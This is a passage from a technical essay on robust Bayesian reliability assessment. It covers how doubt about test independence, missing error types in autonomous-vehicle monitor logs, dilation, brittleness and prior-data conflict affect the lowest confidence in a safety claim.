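Doubt about positive dependence matters a great deal. Suppose an assessor has 90% confidence in a goal of 0.0001, wants to claim that the pfd is at most 0.001, and gives φ₂ a value of 1%. The worst prior puts this 1% just above 0.001 with λ = 1, where the system almost certainly passes. As before, it puts the 90% at 0.0001 and the other 9% just above 0.001, with independent tests in both cases. The lowest confidence after n successes is then

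0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.09 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.999).

The table compares this with the lowest confidence for an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent.

| Failure-free demands | Certain of independence | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 4,394 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | above 99.9% | 37.8% |

With 1% doubt, the lowest confidence peaks at 98.1% and then falls. It returns to its starting value of 90% after about 23,000 successes and approaches zero if the test continues. A failure-free test can bring the assessor to 99% confidence only if the doubt is below about 0.49%.

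The fall happens because a pfd of 0.0001 becomes a poor explanation for a very long run without failures. A system with that pfd has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 independent demands, while a test that cannot produce or detect failures would almost certainly show none. As possible causes of such a test, Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are too easy, a generator that never produces the inputs on which the software fails, and equipment that misses failures. A pfd far below 0.0001 would explain the run just as well, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't give such values a minimum probability.

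If the 90% is instead confidence that the software has no faults at all, the lowest confidence no longer falls, because a perfect system always passes and the 90% keeps its full weight. With 1% doubt about independence, the lowest confidence rises towards 98.9% but no further, because more successes don't help to tell a perfect system from a perfectly correlated test. If the doubt is 10% or more, even the longest test raises the lowest confidence only from 90% to 90.01%.

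The lowest confidence can still fall when the prior for the pfd is fully specified. In an earlier paper, Salako and Zhao tried three Beta priors, each with a mean pfd of 0.0001, and gave positive and negative dependence a probability of 5% each. The priors gave initial probabilities of 60%, 63% and 83% to the claim that the pfd is at most 0.0001. In all three cases, the lowest confidence at first almost matched the ordinary Bayesian result, which assumes independence. It then rose more slowly, reached a peak and fell towards zero, while the ordinary result approached certainty. The two results stayed close for longest under the prior with 83% initial confidence.

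The effect on the bound an assessor can claim is just as large. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 demands without failure and an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the pfd is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a 0.35% probability of positive dependence, the 99% bound is 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high. At that level of doubt, perfect correlation is too likely to ignore, and the failure-free tests reduce its probability only if the pfd is high enough for the first demand to have had a real chance of failing.

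A few failures can eventually lead to more confidence than none. A perfectly correlated system would either always fail or never fail, so seeing both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. For autonomous vehicles, Salako and Zhao use the same floor as Zhao and colleagues. The lowest confidence can approach 100% if some failures are followed by enough failure-free miles, but it eventually falls if no failure ever occurs.

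This recovery also requires enough initial confidence in the engineering goal. If the failures are isolated and φ₂ is at least as large as that confidence, the worst prior can combine every good value of the pfd with perfect correlation, which the mixed results have ruled out. The lowest confidence then stays at zero. The same happens after consecutive failures if φ₁ is at least as large as the initial confidence, because the worst prior can set λ to zero, which makes consecutive failures impossible.

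### Checking one assumption at a time

This work uses CBI as a sensitivity check. The difference between the two columns of the table above shows how much the result depends on the independence assumption, which is the kind of dependence that robust Bayesian analysis examines. The assumption changes the result by only 0.6 percentage points after 830 demands, but after 50,000 the result depends almost entirely on it.

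Salako and Zhao take the general idea from David Draper, who proposed in 1995 that an analyst who doubts a model should replace it with a wider one that includes the original as a special case. Draper puts a single prior on the wider model, whereas Salako and Zhao look for the worst prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The assessor therefore does not have to say exactly how the tests might depend on each other.

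The assessor has to supply φ₂, and few people could say whether their doubt about independence is 0.3% or 0.6%. In the reactor example, 99% confidence is possible with the smaller figure but not the larger. It may be easier to limit the strength of the dependence. In the Klotz model, failures come in bursts that average 1/(1 − λ) failures. If the assessor can rule out bursts that average more than ten failures, λ is at most 0.9 and the lowest confidence levels off near 98.9% instead of falling. If the limit is two failures, λ is at most 0.5 and the assessor reaches 99% after about 3,000 successes, compared with 2,663 under certain independence. Evidence about the test itself, such as evidence that the equipment catches deliberately inserted faults, may therefore be more useful than another 10,000 demands.

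The Klotz model itself assumes that each result depends only on the one before it, that the kind of dependence never changes, and that all failures are alike. An assessor who doubts any of these assumptions can widen the model again, but each wider model requires the assessor to specify more beliefs. In their 2026 study of autonomous-vehicle software, Salako and Muhammad used a similar chain with two types of failure. The lowest confidence again rose and then fell towards zero whenever the assessor had some doubt about independence.

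### Logs that leave out the type of error

That study mainly concerns missing detail in the data. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that checks each of a vehicle's planned manoeuvres and either allows it or intervenes. An unnecessary intervention is a false positive, and a failure to intervene when necessary is a false negative. A log may record that an error occurred but not its type, partly because the type can be hard to establish. If the monitor makes the vehicle brake and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

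The claim is about the total error probability, the sum of the probabilities of the two types of error. An assessor with an incomplete log can count errors and apply CBI to the total. This looks cautious because it uses the worst prior and makes no assumption about which type occurred. If there are no errors, it gives the same answer as an analysis that distinguishes the two types.

Even with a single error, whether the log records its type can determine whether the assessor can reach the required confidence. Suppose an assessor has 90% confidence that the total is at most 0.0001, is certain that it is at least 10⁻⁶, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001. If the log records one error of unknown type, the earlier calculation applies with a floor of 10⁻⁶, and the assessor needs 7,660 decisions in all. If the log records that the error was a false positive, no number of further correct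 decisions is enough.

The stated beliefs limit only the total, so they allow a monitor that sometimes misses a danger but never intervenes unnecessarily. The worst prior can put the whole 90% on such monitors. A false positive then rules them all out, leaving only monitors that fail the claim. If the log shows only "one error", the monitors that never intervene unnecessarily are still possible, because the error could have been a false negative. So even the worst prior for the incomplete log leaves the claim some probability.

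The result is more favourable with the incomplete log because the same prior has to cover both types of error. Under any one prior, the confidence after an error of unknown type is a weighted average of the confidence after a false positive and after a false negative. A prior that gives zero confidence after a false positive may give high confidence after a false negative. With the full log, the assessor can look for the worst prior for the error that happened.

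The assessor can regain confidence after an error of known type by stating a minimum probability for each type. With a minimum of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each, which keeps the total at 10⁻⁶ or more, the example requires about 9,270 decisions. The difference between the analyses with and without types can be much larger for the very small probabilities that matter in vehicle safety. Salako and Muhammad describe a case in which the monitor makes its first error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the log gives the error's type, regaining 95% confidence takes about 10¹³ further correct decisions, a thousand times as many as in the analysis without types.

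CBI's worst case holds only for the likelihood and evidence it uses, so leaving out a feature of the data can make CBI too optimistic, as in Popov's comparison of operating modes. Assuming independence can have the same effect. Under that assumption, a worst case over priors for the pfd gave 99.0% confidence, but a 1% doubt about the model reduced it to 97.7%.

When the error types are missing and nobody can recover them, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the lowest confidence for every combination that fits the log and using the smallest result. For two errors, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each. By the averaging argument above, the smallest result is never higher than the lowest confidence from the total count. If the assessor has stated a minimum only for the total, this safer calculation gives zero confidence after any error, so the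 assessor needs separate evidence about how rare each type of error could be.

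## When the bounds mislead: dilation, brittleness and conflict between prior and data

An analyst whose bounds are too wide can usually narrow them by collecting more data or stating more beliefs, but neither always works. Bounds are also sometimes narrow when they should be wide.

### Evidence that widens the bounds

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and H is an independent event whose probability q could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who knows both outcomes reveals only that they match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and H is true, or the coin landed tails and H is false. The first combination has probability q/2 and the second (1 − q)/2. They add up to 1/2 whatever q is, so Bayes' theorem gives

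P(heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q.

Every prior in the set gave heads a probability of 1/2 before the observer spoke. Afterwards the probability is q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer had reported a mismatch, the probability would have become 1 − q, which has the same range. This effect, in which the bounds widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, is called dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

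Dilation can reverse a safety decision. The two channels from the earlier example each have a 10% chance of being bad, meaning that their pfd is above 0.001, and nothing is known about how the two pfds are related. Suppose an inspection reveals whether channel A is good or bad. If A is good, the chance that B is bad lies between 0 and 11.1%. If A is bad, it lies between 0 and 100%. A regulator who requires 90% confidence in B would accept it before the inspection and reject it after either result, since the lowest confidence falls to 88.9% or to zero. This could not happen to a sensible decision-maker with a single prior, because free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as I. J. Good showed in 1967.

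Roger White considers dilation a defect of imprecise probabilities, because the observer's report seems to have no bearing on the coin for someone who knows nothing about H. He also argues that a person who knows that their probability for heads will soon range from 0 to 1, whatever they hear, should give it that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers by considering each prior separately. The report is irrelevant to heads only if q is exactly 1/2. Someone who was sure of H would learn from a match that the coin had landed heads, and people with different values of q would then disagree about the coin without any of them reasoning badly. Each prior also satisfies White's principle, because a match and a mismatch are equally likely and the average of q and 1 − q is 1/2.

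In a comment on *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* by Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), Constantinos Goutis pointed out that the uncertainty existed before the report, when the probability of both heads and H could already be anything from 0 to 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, add that the most striking examples rest on a confusion about independence. The coin is independent of H, but it is independent of the report only if q is 1/2. Evidence that every prior treats as independent of a claim cannot dilate that claim's probability, so learning whether H is true would leave the probability of heads at 1/2.

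These replies seem right, and dilation correctly reflects what the set implies. The earlier gap of zero is misleading because it came from the symmetry of the coin, not from any knowledge of how the coin relates to the report. An analyst who looked only at that gap would call the inference robust, and a conservative assessor can find that a claim is no longer supported after favourable evidence.

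The analyst can detect dilation in advance by calculating the bounds for every possible result. If the bounds widen in both directions for every result, the set must contain some priors under which a given result raises the probability of the claim and others under which it lowers it. The best remedy is to ask the expert how the result bears on the claim. Two channels from the same designers probably share faults, so the assessor may be able to rule out priors under which a good channel A makes a bad channel B more likely. The lowest confidence in B after a good result is then 90%, and B passes. A bad result would still reduce that lower bound to zero, which few people would find strange.

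Dilation also depends on the type of set. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that, among the usual neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution, only density-ratio classes never dilate any event. Contamination classes dilate some event however small ε is. Dilation is less of a problem with ordinary test data. If the assessor has stated the probability of an interval, and one possible result is more likely under every value inside the interval than under any value outside it, the bounds on the interval's probability cannot dilate. For the reactor's engineering goal, a run without failures is such a result.

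Some writers would instead ignore the evidence. Henry Kyburg's theory always uses the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation but conflicts with Bayes' theorem. A regulator could similarly decide before the inspection to license channel B whatever the inspection showed, and would have 90% confidence in that policy, but would have to license B even after finding that A was bad.

### Data too precise for the stated beliefs

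Each demand in the reactor test has only two possible results, so if the demands are independent, a single number, the pfd, describes how the data arise. A load or a temperature can take infinitely many values, so an analyst who does not trust a standard family, such as the normal distributions, has to treat the whole distribution of the measurements as unknown. The prior is then a distribution over possible distributions, and nobody can specify it completely. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, prove that if the analyst specifies only finitely many features of the prior, the posterior bounds can be as far apart as the quantity being estimated allows once the data are precise enough. They call this brittleness.

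One of their examples fixes only a mean. Suppose each measurement is the load on a component as a fraction of the physical maximum, and a load of 0.75 or more is dangerous. The assessor states only that the expected load, averaged over the prior, is 0.375. If a distribution has mean q, the probability of a dangerous load is at most q/0.75, which is reached when every load is either 0 or 0.75. Averaging this bound over the prior gives an upper value of 0.375/0.75 = 0.5 before any measurements.

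Now suppose the assessor takes ten measurements. All are different, all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and the instrument records each to within 0.001. Although every load was safe, the upper posterior probability of a dangerous load is 1. The following prior comes close to it:

- With probability 99%, the load is always about 0.371.
- With probability 1%, the load is 0.75 on 99.9% of occasions, and the other 0.1% is split evenly among the ten small ranges that the instrument recorded.

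The average expected load is 0.375, as required, and before the test this prior gives a dangerous load a probability of only 1%. But a load that is always 0.371 cannot produce measurements between 0.1 and 0.3, so Bayes' theorem gives all the posterior probability to the second distribution, even though the chance of these ten results in a row under that distribution was only 10⁻⁴⁰. The probability of a dangerous load rises to 99.9%, and shrinking the remaining 0.1% brings it as close to 1 as the analyst likes.

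This worst prior predicted the measurements very badly, giving them a probability of 10⁻⁴², compared with about 10⁻²⁷ if loads were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applying Bayes' theorem does not rule out the prior for this, because it only compares the distributions inside the prior with each other. The worst value that falls to zero after one failure does so for a similar reason, because the worst prior in that case makes failure impossible for every system that meets the claim.

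Stating more beliefs does not necessarily help. Suppose the analyst wants to know the mean load and specifies a prior distribution over the first k moments (the averages of the load, its square, its cube and so on). The first moment is the mean, so this includes a full prior for the quantity of interest. Owhadi and colleagues show that, for any k and any number of measurements, the posterior bounds on the mean still approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise. Removing probability from a very narrow range hardly changes the moments, so for almost every combination of moments, the worst prior can use a distribution that gives the recorded values almost no probability. The only exceptions are combinations whose mean is close to 1.

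The precision at which brittleness is certain to appear depends strongly on k, the number of moments the analyst specifies. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* gives a formula for a prior that is uniform over the possible moments. By that formula, the upper value for the mean is certain to be at least 0.9 if the instrument records to within about 10⁻⁶ with one moment, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with two and 10⁻²³ with five, which is far finer than any instrument can record. This suggests that, at a fixed precision, brittleness fades as the analyst specifies more moments, but it does not prove that five are enough to avoid it with real instruments.

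Small errors in a model can have the same effect. Owhadi and colleagues compare two models that differ only in a narrow range around the one observed value, 0.5. In that range, the second model makes the density a billion times smaller unless its parameter is at least 0.999. The two models give nearly the same probability to every event, and both put the expected mean at about 1/2 before the observation. After the observation, the first still gives 1/2, but the second gives a value close to 1.

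### Robustness against learning

An obvious remedy is to exclude distributions that make the data too improbable. Owhadi and colleagues try this by requiring every allowed distribution to give the data a probability between 1/α and α times that of a reference distribution. In the load example, the highest odds on a dangerous load are even before the test, and the data can multiply them by up to α². The upper posterior probability is then

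α² / (1 + α²).

The upper value stays at 0.5 with α = 1, but then the data are equally probable under every distribution and the analyst learns nothing. The upper value rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and 0.99 with α = 10. If the limit applies to each measurement separately, the errors compound. A tolerance of 1% per measurement gives an upper value of 0.88 after 100 measurements and more than 0.9999 after 500.

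They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. Data can change an opinion only if some distributions predict them better than others, and the worst prior is chosen using the same differences. This does not always happen. The reactor assessor's bounds narrow as the clean run gets longer, because the pfd fixes the probability of every test result and the worst prior cannot change it.

Owhadi and colleagues argue that the worst priors mark directions in which Bayesian inference is unstable, and that the number of such directions grows with the data. This is their answer to the objection that these priors are too strange to matter. They compare the problem to numerical methods for differential equations, which can give wildly wrong answers unless the step sizes satisfy a known condition. Bayesian inference with limited information may need a similar condition, but nobody has found one.

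In an online discussion of *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, the statistician Christian Hennig asked whether requiring smooth or single-peaked densities would remove the sudden drops around the data. Owhadi and Scovel answered for a different kind of robustness, which considers all the data sets that might have occurred, and did not settle whether the suggestion works for bounds based on fixed data. The suggestion looks promising because it would exclude both distributions in the load example, one with a single spike and the other with eleven. Limits on shape also excluded the most damaging priors for the reactor claim.

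David Rohde proposed dividing the scale into intervals and stating a probability for each. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this gives robust bounds if the intervals are coarse enough, though the analyst gives up some long-run accuracy. In the load example, the assessor could record only whether each load was dangerous. Ten safe loads then favour distributions with fewer dangerous ones, so the probability of a dangerous load cannot rise under any prior, and the upper value cannot exceed 0.5. It does not fall either, because the set includes a prior that puts all its probability on a chance of exactly 0.5. To learn more, the assessor has to state another belief that excludes this prior.

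Brittleness makes both measures less useful, but their errors are on the side of caution. The gap correctly shows that the answer depends on unstated features of the prior, but it no longer distinguishes good data from bad. The worst value is the worst conceivable one, so a conservative assessor rejects every claim that is not certain from the start. A bound that stays at the limit of what is possible as data accumulate is a sign of brittleness. The analyst should then look at the worst prior and check how well it predicted the data. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* also recommends using simpler models and comparing the real data with data simulated from the model.

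### Narrow bounds when prior and data disagree

A set of priors can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose an engineer expects a new pump to start on between 70% and 90% of attempts, and gives this opinion the weight of ten trials. A conventional Beta prior with mean y and a weight of n₀ trials leads, after s successes in n trials, to an expected success rate of

(n₀y + s) / (n₀ + n).

Eight successes in ten trials agree with the engineer's opinion and give bounds of 0.75 and 0.85. If the pump fails all ten times, the bounds are 0.35 and 0.45. The second result conflicts with every prior in the set, but the bounds are 0.10 apart in both cases.

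Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, explain why the gap between the bounds does not depend on the results when all the priors have the same weight, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. Updating a prior of this kind gives a posterior mean that is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. With the same weight on every prior, the successes add the same amount to every posterior mean.

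Letting the weight vary solves the problem, because the data move a prior with less weight further when the two conflict. The table shows the bounds when the engineer's opinion can count for anywhere from two to ten trials.

| Successes in ten trials | Weight of ten trials | Weight of two to ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.75–0.85 |
| 0 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.12–0.45 |

The extra width is proportional to the distance between the observed rate and the nearest prior mean, so it disappears when the two are equal. The wider range does not determine whether to trust the opinion or the trials, and ten failures in a row are not enough to decide.

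Walter and Coolen go further with sets that also narrow when the data agree closely with the prior. In these sets, the lightest prior has a single possible mean. The range of means widens as the prior's weight increases and then narrows again, so the set looks like a boat on their axes. In one of their examples, the prior mean can be anything from about 0.32 to 0.68. Five successes in ten trials give bounds of about 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.37 and 0.63 for a simpler set with the same ranges of means and weights. Ten successes give 0.63 and 0.95. The analyst has to choose several numbers to define the boat, and Walter and Coolen leave open how to obtain them from an expert.

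A fixed weight makes both measures misleading, sometimes dangerously. The gap between the bounds is narrow, so the inference looks settled even when the prior and the data flatly disagree. The worst value is also too favourable if the data are worse than the engineer expected. With a fixed weight, the pump that failed ten times would still meet a requirement that its expected success rate be at least 0.3, but with the wider range of weights it would not.

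### Conflict as a cause of sensitivity

Contamination classes do respond to conflict between prior and data. In the reactor example, the lower value fell furthest for the stated prior that had predicted the test poorly. Al Labadi and Evans (2017) study this link in *Optimal Robustness Results for Relative Belief Inferences and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*. They divide the probability another prior gave the data by the probability the stated prior gave them. The largest possible value of this ratio determines how much a small contamination can matter.

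A separate check for conflict computes the probability, under the stated prior, of data at least as improbable as those observed. A very small probability means that the data lie far from the values the prior made likely. In one example, the prior for an unknown mean is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the data are 20 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The other example concerns a chance of success with a prior mean of 0.2.

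| Data | Result of the check | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 measurements averaging 0.26 | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| 20 measurements averaging 4.09 | 0.0005 | 2,097 |
| 3 successes in 20 trials | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 17 successes in 20 trials | 0.000006 | 46,396 |

A 1% contamination can account for at most 4.5% of the posterior when the ratio is 4.7, but up to 95% when it is 2,097. In the second case, the answer may depend almost entirely on a part of the prior that the analyst considered negligible.

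When a model has several unknowns, the check can show which part of the prior conflicts with the data. Al Labadi and Evans generated 20 measurements that fitted the prior for the variance but were far from the prior for the mean. The largest ratio was only 1.7 for the variance but about 8 billion for the mean. They recommend checking the model before the prior, because a conflict with the prior means little if the model is wrong.

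If the prior and the data conflict, they suggest replacing the prior with a less informative one. They accept that people may object to choosing a prior after seeing the data, but think it is necessary for a valid account of the evidence. An analyst who uses a set of priors can avoid some of this difficulty by including weaker priors from the start, as Walter and Coolen do.

Passing the check does not guarantee robustness. In the reactor test, the uniform prior makes every number of failures from 0 to 4,602 equally probable, so no result is surprising and the check always gives 1. The ratio is nevertheless 4,603, because a perfect system is certain to pass the test, while the probability of passing under the uniform prior is only 1 in 4,603. For the prior density 1,000(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, the ratio is 5.6. An assessor should therefore calculate the ratio as well as the check, particularly when the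 prior is so spread out that no result would be surprising.
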